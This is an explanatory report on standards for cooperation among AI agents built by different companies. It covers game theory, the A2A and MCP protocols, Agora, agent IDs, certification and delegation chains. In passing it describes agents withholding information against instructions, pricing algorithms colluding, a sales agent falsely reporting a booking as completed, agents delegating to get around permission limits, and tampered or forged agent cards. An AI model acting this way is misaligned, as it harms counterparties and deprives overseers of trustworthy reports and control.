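# Interoperability and transparency standards for cooperation among AI agents

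## Why AI agents built by different companies may fail to cooperate

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as making purchases or sending messages, on someone's behalf. As more companies use agents, those agents increasingly deal with agents built by other companies, and no single designer controls both sides. Engineers and researchers have proposed technical standards to improve these interactions. An interoperability standard is a published specification that lets systems from different makers exchange messages and act on them. A transparency standard is a published specification of what an agent or its maker discloses, to whom, and how others can check it. How much these standards can help depends on why agents would fail to cooperate without them.

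*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) names two differences between agents and older software. A chatbot deals only with its user, while an agent also acts on outside services, such as a flight-booking website. Agents can also work from incomplete instructions by filling the gaps themselves, which conventional programs can't do. Two agents from different makers may fill the same gap differently.

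### A delivery between two companies

A furniture retailer might ask an AI purchasing agent to get 400 chairs into its warehouse before a sale begins. If the chair manufacturer takes orders through an AI sales agent, the two agents have to agree on a price, a date and a slot at the loading dock.

The retailer (the buyer) and the manufacturer (the supplier) are the principals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Each agent is the other's counterparty, a term that also covers a person or online service that an agent deals with. Each agent has a developer, which builds the model or the agent, and a deployer, which runs it for users. One company may do both. The buyer might run its own agent on a model from an AI laboratory, while the supplier rents a finished agent from a software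 vendor. Four organisations are then involved in one delivery of chairs, and none of them can rewrite both agents.

Conflicts between agents would hardly matter inside a single company. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol that serves several principals at once, explains the difference in terms of orchestrators, the programs that assign tasks to worker agents. An orchestrator can settle a clash between two of its own workers. But when a buyer's orchestrator deals with a supplier's, no other orchestrator has the authority to settle a clash between them.

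### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in systems of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share an objective but cannot align their behaviour. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, one on the American rule that drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. A separate vision model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without the fine-tuning. The models are old and the experimenters deliberately gave them conflicting conventions, so the failure rate does not show how often present agents would fail. But present agents can fail in the same way, because a convention that works among agents that share it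 can fail when others follow a different one.

Conflict here means any outcome between parties with partly different interests where another outcome would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if everybody has such an assistant, the restaurants fill up with bookings that will mostly be cancelled.

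Collusion is cooperation that benefits the agents involved and harms others. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Assad and co-authors, in which adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted towards collusion at drivers' expense.

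The petrol case is the reason for defining success narrowly. An outcome is cooperative, as the petrol stations' was, if all the interacting parties prefer it to the one they would otherwise reach. Its effect on outsiders is a separate question.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion, however, arise from the agents' objectives, and more capable agents may make the results worse.

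### Why both sides may choose to defect

Suppose the two agents have agreed on a delivery slot on Thursday morning. The supplier's agent can hold a lorry for that slot, or it can promise the same lorry to two customers and wait to see which order goes ahead. The buyer's agent can commit to the order, or it can place the same order with three other manufacturers and cancel the surplus on Wednesday night. In each case, the reliable choice is cooperating and the other is defecting. Cooperating costs a party 1 unit of profit and brings the other party 2. If both defect, they still trade, but less reliably, and earn 1 unit each.

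| Payoffs (buyer, supplier) | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | (2,2) | (0,3) |
| Buyer defects | (3,0) | (1,1) |

AI agents built by different companies may face a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents in this game and reports that recent models consistently choose not to cooperate when no mechanism supports cooperation.

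Game theorists would expect this result, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium among the table's four cells. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Where both parties cooperate, either can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. Where only one cooperates, that party can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Where both defect, a party that switches to cooperation on its own loses money, falling from 1 to 0.

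Choosing at random does not give a party a better option than defecting. If a party cooperates with probability *p* and its counterparty with probability *q*, the party's expected payoff is 1 − *p* + 2*q*. The party controls only *p*, and raising *p* lowers its payoff whatever *q* is, so defection strictly dominates cooperation.

Even if the supplier's agent promises to hold the lorry, it still earns more by overbooking. Each agent does exactly what its principal would want, given what the other does, yet the two companies end up with 1 unit each when they could have had 2. Hammond and colleagues make the general point, under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", that agents can faithfully serve their own principals and still produce a result that is bad for all of them.

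All of this assumes a single encounter with nothing to enforce the deal. Repeated business, reputation and contracts change the game.

### When the parties only need to match

One step earlier, the buyer's agent sends its order in format X or format Y, and the supplier's agent can read one or the other. If the formats match, the order goes through and each side earns 2; otherwise, each earns 0.

This is a pure coordination game with an equilibrium in each matching cell. Once both agents use the same option, X or Y, neither gains by switching alone. Neither is tempted to cheat, but they can still fail to coordinate because the payoffs give them no reason to choose X over Y. If each tosses a coin, they will choose differently half the time.

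In this case, agents can coordinate just by communicating. As Hammond and colleagues observe, one agent can announce what it intends to do and the others can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. A published format works like such an announcement, made once and in advance to everyone. Real companies are less indifferent between formats than the players in the game, since each would rather keep the one it already uses, but they would usually still prefer a shared format to incompatible ones.

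### Three kinds of divergence

Divergence is incompatibility between separately built agents. It can lie in their message formats, in their conventions, or in their strategies and objectives.

Format mismatches tend to become obvious quickly. For example, a supplier's agent that requires a structured order with a quantity field returns an error when it receives a paragraph of prose.

Differences in convention are harder to notice, because the message arrives intact but each agent interprets it differently. If a buyer's agent requests delivery on 05/06, meaning 5 June, the seller's agent may schedule it for 6 May. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 protocols for agent communication and found increasingly mature support for delivering and structuring messages, but much less for checking what they mean. In the paper's example, a human travel agent told to book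 a flight to Springfield would ask which Springfield, but current protocols have no built-in step for asking.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two agents each received a copy of the same small maze with about half the cells hidden. The agents talked freely until they agreed on a route. In one conversation, the first agent gave positions as row and column, but the second read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) read the same in either order, so nothing alerted the agents to their different conventions. The mismatch occurred even though both agents ran on the same developer's model, grok-3.

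Nearly all of the 32 models in that study did worse when talking with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves of the maze. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) breaks a similar shortfall down into stages of the conversation, such as establishing common ground and asking for missing facts. It reports that simple fixes can repair failures at those stages, though they could not repair poor reasoning. That is mildly encouraging for standards, which are a similar kind of fix.

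Agents that understand each other perfectly can still have different objectives and strategies. The buyer wants a low price, for example, and the supplier wants a high one. An agent's strategy can also depart from its instructions. In the experiments of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), every agent was instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue, and agents lost nothing by sharing information. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible result and others stayed below 20%, partly because agents withheld or delayed information. A counterparty that relied on the instructions to predict how these agents would behave would have badly misjudged some of them.

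### What a standard can and cannot settle

A standards body can settle a format or convention by writing it down. For example, it can require dates in the order year, month, day, and anyone who receives a message can see whether the sender complied. The choice is largely arbitrary, but once others have adopted it, each party does best by following it, so the standard needs little policing. Matching choices are an equilibrium of the coordination game for the same reason.

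A clause requiring agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have none of these advantages. Each party would gain by breaking it, and a breach might not be discovered until the lorry failed to arrive on Thursday morning. A clause that rewrote the agents' objectives would be no better, because the buyer doesn't want a purchasing agent that is indifferent to price. Hammond and colleagues similarly conclude that when agents come from independent, self-interested developers, remedies that depend on changing the agents' objectives or giving them all the same learning algorithm are unlikely to help.

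Under current protocols, two agents can be fully interoperable without either knowing how the other decides. One example is A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that agents use to find each other and exchange tasks. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for distributed systems that uses A2A, notes that agents collaborate over the protocol without exposing their memory or logic, and that the A2A specification does not define negotiation or conflict resolution as such.

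For strategies and objectives, the two remaining options are disclosure and changing the incentives. Disclosure, which transparency standards cover, leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets a party base its choice on what it has learned about its counterparty. Incentives can be changed by penalizing defection. In the table above, a party gets exactly 1 unit less by cooperating than by defecting, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 1 unit for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other side does. A mechanism that enforces a promise in this way, such as escrow or a contract with penalties, is called a commitment device.

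### Infrastructure outside the agent

Message formats, disclosures and commitment devices are all forms of what Chan and colleagues call agent infrastructure. They define it as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with their surroundings. The definition excludes whatever an agent needs just to run, such as its memory system or cloud computing. They describe three functions of this infrastructure, each of which applies to the delivery of chairs.

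- Attribution ties actions and other information to a particular agent, user or company. The supplier may want proof that the purchasing agent really acts for the retailer. It might get this from an agent ID, a unique identifier for one running agent, and from a certificate, a signed claim about the agent that others can verify and the issuer can revoke.
- Interaction covers the means by which agents deal with their counterparties. The message protocol belongs here, and so does the escrow account that holds the buyer's deposit.
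- Response means detecting and remedying harm. If the buyer's agent orders 4,000 chairs by mistake, somebody needs a way to report the incident and, with luck, to reverse the order.

Most research on making agents behave well works on the agent itself, through training or prompting. Chan and colleagues compare this work to driver training, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, and regard the two as complementary. But training is a weaker safeguard between strangers, because a buyer can choose a well-trained agent for itself but has no say over the supplier's. Similarly, Tewolde and colleagues point out that prompts and fine-tuning that make models more prosocial work only if users or model providers choose to apply them.

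Infrastructure can influence an agent through the parties that deal with it. Browsers warn users about websites that lack a secure connection, and a certification system could similarly warn agents against dealing with counterparties that lack certain safeguards. Chan and colleagues describe infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms, but "not itself a complete solution".

### The claim under test

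In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) of the Cooperative AI Foundation compare AI agents to ships. Vessels from competing nations broadcast their position, speed and ownership, and adjust course around each other. The paper proposes registries, unique IDs and central incident reporting to do the same job for agents. The comparison slightly overstates what standards can do alone, since ships also sail under maritime law, and the paper also calls for legal agreements alongside the technical systems.

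Davidson and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that nobody can define in advance a fixed protocol for every situation agents will meet, or enforce one on agents that several parties control. They hope instead for agents that can work out a common language on the spot. Their point about enforcement is much weaker where the parties only need to use the same format, because each has little reason to depart from one that everyone else uses. It applies fully in a social dilemma, where a standard would have to provide verifiable disclosure or change incentives to alter what the agents do.

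The claim under test is that shared standards make cooperative outcomes more likely even when nobody controls all the agents.

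## How shared protocols let agents find each other and exchange work

To order 400 chairs, the retailer's purchasing agent has to check how many the retailer already has in stock and then place an order with the manufacturer's sales agent. An open standard covers each of these jobs. MCP (Model Context Protocol), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. A2A, which Google published in 2025, connects agents to other agents. *A2A and MCP*, a page in the A2A documentation, recommends "MCP for tools and A2A for agents".

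### MCP for tools, A2A for agents

In MCP, a program called a server publishes a list of functions and describes the inputs each one accepts. An MCP server for the retailer's warehouse database, for example, could offer a function for checking stock. The purchasing agent's software fetches the list, chooses a function and sends a request with the function's name and inputs. The server returns a result or a standard error. Yuan and colleagues explain that the software can therefore discover functions without a programmer writing them in beforehand, and can check that a call has the right form.

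Delegating work to another company's agent is less predictable. The sales agent may ask a question, take two days or turn the order down. The manufacturer also won't want to show a customer how it sets prices. A2A therefore treats the other agent as opaque, as Ghumare (2026) explains in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*. The client doesn't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It gets a description of the agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through.

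A single order can involve both protocols. The sales agent receives the order over A2A, then checks the lorry schedule over MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) calls MCP the vertical layer and A2A the horizontal one.

### Ordering chairs over A2A

The purchasing agent starts by fetching the sales agent's Agent Card, a machine-readable file describing what an A2A agent can do and how to reach it. The file is stored at a fixed path on the manufacturer's web domain, so the purchasing agent must already know the domain unless it gets the card from a registry or its own settings.

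The main fields of the manufacturer's card might look like this:

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | What the agent is and what work it does | Trade orders: quotes prices and books deliveries |
| `provider` | The organisation behind the agent | The chair manufacturer |
| `version` | The version of the agent, not of A2A | 2.3.0 |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Addresses in order of preference, each with a transport method and an A2A version | A2A 1.0 first, then A2A 0.3 |
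| `capabilities` | Optional features of the protocol | Live updates and notifications |
| `skills` | Jobs the agent accepts, with sample requests | "Quote for 400 stacking chairs" |
| Input and output modes | Formats the agent can read and produce | Plain text and structured data |

Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference page describes a trimmed version of the card and lists the name, description, interfaces, version and skills as required. A full card also specifies how clients must authenticate. All of this is the maker's own description of its agent. Ghumare compares the card's sample requests to product copy because other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

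Next, the purchasing agent checks the card's signature, if it has one. Without this check, according to the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, someone who tampers with a card or substitutes another can send the purchasing agent to the wrong address, remove a login requirement or advertise capabilities that the real agent lacks. Ordinary web encryption protects only the connection over which the card arrives, whereas a signature stays with the card and still works after a registry has stored a copy and passed it on.

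The same data can appear with different spacing or field order, so the signer first puts the card into a standard form. The purchasing agent does the same before checking the signature against the signer's key. Signing is optional, and a fraudster can sign a card too. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's blog post, points out that a valid signature is not enough, because the client also needs a policy on which signers to trust.

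The card is usually public, but the service behind it is not, so the purchasing agent logs in by whatever method the card specifies, for example by attaching an access token to each request. It then uses the first interface on the list that it can. It states the A2A version in every request, because the sales agent's server treats a request without a version as 0.3, the last version before 1.0. If the server does not support the stated version, it returns an error.

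The purchasing agent can now send the order as an A2A message, which consists of parts. Each part can be text, raw file data, a web link or structured data. The order might contain a sentence explaining what the retailer wants and a structured part with the quantity and the date. The sales agent can answer a simple question, such as the price of one chair, with a message. For an order, it would normally create a task, which has its own ID and is always in one of nine states.

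| State | In the chair order |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The sales agent has received the order |
| Working | It is looking for a lorry |
| Input required | It needs to know which of the retailer's two loading docks to use |
| Authentication required | It needs a further credential before it can go on |
| Completed | It has booked the delivery |
| Failed | The booking system broke down |
| Cancelled | The retailer withdrew the order |
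| Rejected | The manufacturer declined the order |
| Unspecified | A technical placeholder |

If the sales agent asks about the loading dock, the purchasing agent answers under the same task ID and work resumes. The completed, failed, cancelled and rejected states are final, and any further message to a task in one of them produces an error. A retailer that wants to change a completed order has to open a new task.

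The purchasing agent can follow progress by asking at intervals, by keeping a connection open for live updates, or by giving the sales agent a web address to send notifications to. Notifications suit an order that takes days. Ghumare reports that senders should retry failed notifications and that receivers should expect duplicates, so the retailer's system must not record a second delivery when the same notice arrives twice. At the end, the sales agent returns an artifact, A2A's word for the output of a task, which here would be a booking confirmation for Thursday morning.

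### What changed in 2026

The A2A project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. The new version replaced the card's single address with a list of interfaces, changed the message format and added a standard way to sign cards. It also let clients list tasks. Before that, a client that lost its task IDs also lost the work, according to the second part of Ghumare's guide in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* series. In the summary of their talk at AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe (2026), two maintainers of the protocol call some of the breaking changes unavoidable.

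MCP also changed substantially in its revision of 28 July 2026. Previously, a client opened with a handshake in which the two sides agreed on a version and optional features. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to attach to each later request. A company that ran ten copies of its server had to route every request to a copy that recognised the session. The revision removed both the handshake and the sessions (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). Each request now carries the version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it.

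Some jobs still require keeping track of earlier steps. When the purchasing agent reserves warehouse space, for example, the server can issue a reservation number, which the agent later includes as an ordinary input in its request to confirm.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project says in its post on the release candidate that operators can now use ordinary equipment to spread requests across servers. The project also adopted a formal policy for retiring old features. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, features such as long-running tasks can now be optional extensions with their own version numbers, so developers who don't need them can ignore them.

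MCP has let a server use the client's language model, so the server's operator has not had to pay for one. The July revision deprecates this feature, and noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* notes that this moves the cost to whoever builds the server.

### Two agents can support A2A and still fail to connect

A2A's change of format shows how little the words "supports A2A" can guarantee. The same order looks different in the two versions:

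| | A2A 0.3 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the order | `{"kind": "text", "text": "400 chairs"}` | `{"text": "400 chairs"}` |
| Sender's role | `user` | `ROLE_USER` |
| State of the task | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| Agent's address | `url`, directly on the card | `url`, inside `supportedInterfaces` |

A person would easily see that both versions are requests for 400 chairs. But a program written for 0.3 uses the `kind` field to identify the type of content that follows, and 1.0 no longer has that field.

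*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a test of what happens when teams upgrade at different times. The test paired two clients with three servers, using the project's Python software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library. Each server ran an agent that always returned the same greeting.

| | Server 0.3 | Server 1.0, default settings | Server 1.0, compatibility switched on |
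|---|---|---|---|
| Client 0.3 | Works | Fails | Works |
| Client 1.0 | Works | Works | Works |

In the failed pairing, the old client fetched the card, did not find the address in the expected place, and stopped before writing a message. In the delivery case, a manufacturer that upgraded its sales agent with the default settings would lock out every customer still on 0.3. To prevent this, it would have to list the old version on its card and turn on a compatibility setting in its server. Even then, some platforms keep their own copy of the card. On Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for company agents, somebody has to update that copy after an upgrade, according to the post.

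Five successes out of six is encouraging for a breaking change, but the test was tiny. It covered one toy agent and one language's SDK, and it did not measure message loss under heavy traffic or check whether two agents understood an order the same way.

Other SDKs handled the change differently. Quarkus, a Java software project, announced an early 1.0 release of the Java SDK that deliberately dropped compatibility with 0.3. The JavaScript SDK reached its general 1.0 release on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze. The software company Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation describes a service that publishes 0.3 cards. An agent built on the early Java release probably couldn't use that service, even though both support A2A.

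Documents can also disagree about how a single version works. A copy of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the operation for sending a message to return immediately. Ghumare says the same operation waits, by default, until the task finishes or needs input. A developer who expects an immediate answer may build a purchasing agent that drops the connection while the sales agent is still looking for a lorry.

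Most of these failures produce an error that an engineer can trace, but the delivery date 05/06 would pass through either version of A2A without an error, because the protocol does not specify the order of day and month inside a company's own data.

### Agora lets agents write their own formats

In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) consider it infeasible for general-purpose agents to rely on a standard format for everything companies exchange, from dates to chair orders. They describe a trade-off between versatility (agents can discuss many subjects), efficiency (messages take little compute to process) and portability (developers need little work to support the system). A fixed format for bank data is efficient and portable but covers only banking. Natural language covers nearly anything, but each message requires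 running a language model and can be ambiguous.

Their alternative, Agora, lets agents begin in natural language and agree on a stricter format once they talk often enough to make it worthwhile. The agents record this format in a protocol document, a plain-text description of everything another agent needs to use the format. Each agent's language model can then write an ordinary program to handle its side of the exchange. Later messages go from program to program, and the agents return to natural language only if something fails.

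Each message carries its body, a hash of the document that describes its format, and a list of places to download that document. The hash is a short code computed from the document's text, and the receiver recomputes it to check that it has the same text as the sender. No central body has to number or approve the formats, and agents that have never interacted can reuse a format that others wrote.

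In a first demonstration, a tour company's agent regularly asked a weather agent for forecasts. The two ran on models from different developers, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. After a few rounds of negotiation, they agreed on a format in which the request gave a place and a date, and the reply gave the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043, while an exchange in natural language cost $0.020 on average, so the format paid for itself by the third forecast.

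Of the 100 agents in a second demonstration, 85 were assistants and 15 offered services such as taxis and food delivery. For 1,000 requests, the model calls cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 when the agents used only natural language. As agents shared their protocol documents, they converged on common formats for particular jobs without anyone choosing those formats for them.

These prices are two years old, but a short program should still be cheaper to run than a language model. The bigger limitation is that the cost comparison doesn't measure how often agents got an order right. The researchers also built the whole network, told the agents where to find each service and gave them no reason to mislead each other. A retailer and a manufacturer could agree on a format that requires a date but forget to specify whether the day or the month comes first. The matching hash would then prove only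 that both had the same incomplete document.

Agora also needs a small fixed standard of its own, since every agent must be able to send a hash and fetch a document. For chair orders, it might be sensible to use published formats for whatever most companies share and negotiated formats for the rest. Agora allows this, because an existing standard can serve as a protocol document.

### What the protocols leave out

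In their survey, Yuan and colleagues also scored each protocol on whether it helps agents to clarify a request, keep a shared context and verify that they mean the same thing. MCP offers little or nothing on any of the three. A2A explicitly supports clarification and shared context and partially supports verification, while Agora explicitly supports all three. The scores are the researchers' judgements, based mainly on the specifications. A2A's input-required state lets an agent ask which Springfield a customer means, but the agent first has to notice that there is more than one. An agent that confidently reads 05/06 as 6 May won't ask whether it means 5 June.

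A larger gap is in support for strategy. The core concepts in A2A's specification include cards, messages, tasks and artifacts, and its operations include sending messages and following or cancelling tasks. None of these is specifically for declaring an intention, making a binding promise or dividing the gains from a deal. A2A also keeps each agent's plans private, which companies need to negotiate at all. Developers can add functions through extensions, as they have for authorising payments, but an extension doesn't help a counterparty that doesn't support it.

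A2A's rules allow both kinds of defection in the delivery case. When the purchasing agent cancels its surplus orders, each request has fields for the task's ID, a routing label and free-form notes, but none specifically for a cancellation fee. A2A also requires servers to show each client only the tasks it has permission to see, which protects trade secrets but keeps customers from discovering that a lorry is double-booked.

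Messages can be false as well. The sales agent can mark the task as completed and return a confirmation for Thursday morning even though no lorry exists. The purchasing agent's software can check that "completed" is a permitted state and that the confirmation is in a readable format. The signature on the card helps to establish who published it, but does not show that the agent's messages are true.

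KQML and FIPA-ACL, two languages for software agents from the 1990s and early 2000s, went further than newer standards by letting agents label messages as commitments, beliefs or intentions. Yuan and colleagues explain that these languages were too rigid for open-ended use because they depended on formal vocabularies that people had to write by hand. Modern language models might handle such labels better. A label would at least make clear whether "we can deliver on Thursday" is a promise or an estimate, although the manufacturer could still break the promise by giving the lorry to another customer.

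## How an agent can show who it acts for and what has been checked

The manufacturer's sales agent receives an order for 400 chairs from an agent that claims to be buying for the retailer. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, points out that MCP and A2A define how agents communicate but not who they are. A signed Agent Card helps to establish who published the card, but the manufacturer also wants to know who will pay if the order is a mistake, whether anybody has tested the purchasing agent, and whether the sales agent can recognise the purchasing agent if it comes back next week.

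### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

In their paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues propose separate tools for showing who an agent acts for and what has been checked. Identity binding links an agent, or something it did, to a legally recognised person or company. For the purchasing agent, this means authenticating the retailer and then linking it to the agent. AI agents are not legal entities, so a manufacturer that wants its money back needs a company to pursue. The link can be private. A trusted intermediary could hold the retailer's name and release it only in a dispute, much as internet providers can identify a customer during a criminal investigation.

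Certification covers an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its orders. The user, the deployer or an outside auditor can certify these properties.

An agent ID identifies one running agent, or instance. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, treat an instance as roughly a single chat session, with one user and one history. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. Information about the model doesn't distinguish them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes this point about the model hash, a short code that is the same for every agent on a given release.

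An ID can also carry certificates, a record of past incidents and the name of the responsible company, but a genuine ID may have none of these. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates identity from reliability, because a bank can know who an agent acts for, and with what authority, without knowing how well the agent works.

### One check, step by step

Suppose the retailer's software vendor has issued the purchasing agent an ID, and an auditor has added a signed certificate. The sales agent could check them as follows:

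1. It receives the ID with the purchasing agent's first message.
2. It verifies the signatures with the issuers' public keys. It also sends the purchasing agent a random number to sign with that agent's own private key, which a thief who has only copied the ID doesn't have.
3. It looks for the vendor and the auditor on the manufacturer's list of trusted issuers.
4. It asks both issuers whether they have revoked anything.
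5. It reads the claims. The retailer answers for orders up to €50,000, and a person approves any order above €10,000.
6. It decides whether to deal. The chairs cost €30,000, so it might accept the order once it has seen the approval.

These steps address three attacks that *IDs for AI Systems* describes. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the counterparty, forge one in a reputable issuer's name, or attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. Web encryption protects against alteration, and signatures protect against forgery. Preventing the misuse of a genuine ID requires a link between the ID and the agent's actual messages, which the random number is meant to provide.

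*AgentDID* (2026) proposes an identity system in which, before signing anything, the issuer checks that an agent runs on the model it claims and can use the tools it declares. Cryptography can't ensure that an issuer makes these checks. A less careful issuer could sign whatever the agent's owner typed into a form, and the signature would still verify.

Companies can easily forget to revoke an agent's access. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026), the security company Arrakis examined thousands of its customers' agents and found that about 76% of those still enabled had not run for 60 days. Some of these may run only once a quarter, but 19% of the agents examined used keys or tokens that never expired. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed login system for agents, instead uses short-lived tokens and revokes an agent's credential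 when its authorisation expires, an administrator intervenes or the record of its actions has a break in it.

The check also works only if the sales agent can read the ID. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that company platforms increasingly issue agent identifiers in their own formats, while NIST, the US standards agency, has only begun work on agent identity. The bibliography of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) lists separate draft standards for agent certificates, delegation receipts and agent identity. A manufacturer with customers on five platforms might need five versions of the same check.

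### When the agent delegates

The purchasing agent might leave the delivery booking to a sub-agent. The sub-agent's own ID would not show that the retailer had authorised the booking, so the sub-agent has to present a chain of authorisation from the retailer to the purchasing agent, and from the purchasing agent to itself.

In *Agent Authenticator*, each link in the chain is a mandate, which states what the agent may do, with whom and until when. An agent can't pass on more authority than its own mandate gives it. If the purchasing agent may deal with two manufacturers until Friday, it can give the sub-agent a mandate to book deliveries with one of them until Thursday. It can't add a third manufacturer or extend the mandate to Saturday. The sales agent checks each signature and confirms that no mandate exceeds the one above it.

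These checks seem to take little time and add little data. *AIP* reports that one version of its software verified a simple token in 0.049 milliseconds, and that each further delegation added 340–380 bytes to a chained token. The software also rejected all 600 test attacks. The designers were testing their own system, but even a much slower version would hardly delay an order for chairs.

A ban on widening mandates doesn't help when an agent delegates to one that already has a wider mandate. Help Net Security describes agents that pass a task to a second agent, which runs under the second agent's own credentials. The first agent then gets results that its own permissions might not have allowed, although nobody transferred any permissions. A user can also break the chain of delegation by manually copying text from one instance into a new one.

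### What logs and incident reports add

Agent IDs can help trace harm that is discovered only after an interaction. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a case in which a user starts an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents through several deployers. The telephone company logs each call with the sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, perhaps with a warrant, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police could also trace internet addresses, so the paper claims only that IDs would save time. Scammers could avoid being traced this way by choosing deployers that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect calls without one.

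IDs also let different services recognise the same faulty agent. A service can already block an agent by cancelling its access key, but the agent can keep using other services. If several services report the same ID, the deployer can see that the reports concern one instance and shut that instance down.

Such reports often leave out important details. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list, compiled by the security vendor Manifold, of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases, and the exact model and version in 12%. A manufacturer usually couldn't have learned from these reports whether its customer's agent had the same fault.

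### Which claims can somebody check?

Chan and colleagues suggest several claims that a certificate could contain. Some are much easier to verify than others:

| Claim | What a checker can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer answers for this agent | Authenticate the retailer and ask it to confirm | Whether the retailer can pay |
| The agent can use certain tools | Ask the agent to use each one | Whether it has others |
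| A person reviews large orders | Inspect the approval records | Whether that person reads the orders before approving them |
| The agent deletes confidential prices after a deal | Inspect its memory and the deletion procedure | Whether a copy survives elsewhere |
| The agent will keep its promises | Test it and look at its record | What it will do in a situation that nobody tested |

Checking how an agent handles data can expose that data, since an auditor may need to see a conversation the parties wanted to keep private. Privacy-preserving audits are still an open research problem.

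The last claim in the table matters most to the retailer, who wants to know whether the sales agent will hold the lorry. Chan and colleagues warn that certificates should cover only what somebody can feasibly know about an agent, and they doubt that anyone can put a useful upper limit on the chance that it will ever break a safety rule. Sometimes a counterparty can check the work instead, for example by testing code that an agent has written. The retailer can count the chairs on Thursday, but by then it will be too late to find another supplier for the sale. If any are missing, the first claim in the table becomes important, because the retailer needs to know whom to hold responsible.

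A true claim can also go out of date. OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 after March 2023, but as of April 2024 it had not updated the system card, which describes the model's properties and tests. An ID that linked to the card would have given readers outdated information even though it passed every signature check.

### When a new name costs too little

A bad record deters cheating only if the cheater can't get rid of it. Suppose the manufacturer plays the delivery game with a different customer each round. Customers cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who has a clean record, but defect against known cheaters.

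A manufacturer that always cooperates earns 2 a round. If it double-books its lorry, it earns 3 once, but can earn no more than 1 in the next round under the same name. If it takes a new name, it is treated as a newcomer and can earn 3 again. If a new identity costs *c*, defecting and renaming earns 3 − *c* in every round. At *c* = 0.50, for example, that is 2.50 a round, which is still more than cooperation earns. Cooperation earns more only if 2 > 3 − *c*, or *c* > 1.

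Agent IDs are designed to be easy to create, so a deployer can generate one whenever a user clicks "new chat". A reputation attached only to the instance would therefore deter hardly anyone from misbehaving. Customers would do better to attach it to the company through identity binding, since founding a new company is usually much harder than starting a new chat.

Customers could also stop trusting newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models players who meet at random, see everything done under each other's current names and can change names for free. Cooperation survives if newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes defect against them. If customers in the delivery game defected against every new name, a manufacturer that kept changing names would earn at most 1 a round, so it would no longer gain by doing so. eBay sellers did something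 similar when they waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers at once.

Honest newcomers lose out. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. By their formula, if newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, the average payoff is about 5% below that of full cooperation, on a scale where mutual defection earns zero.

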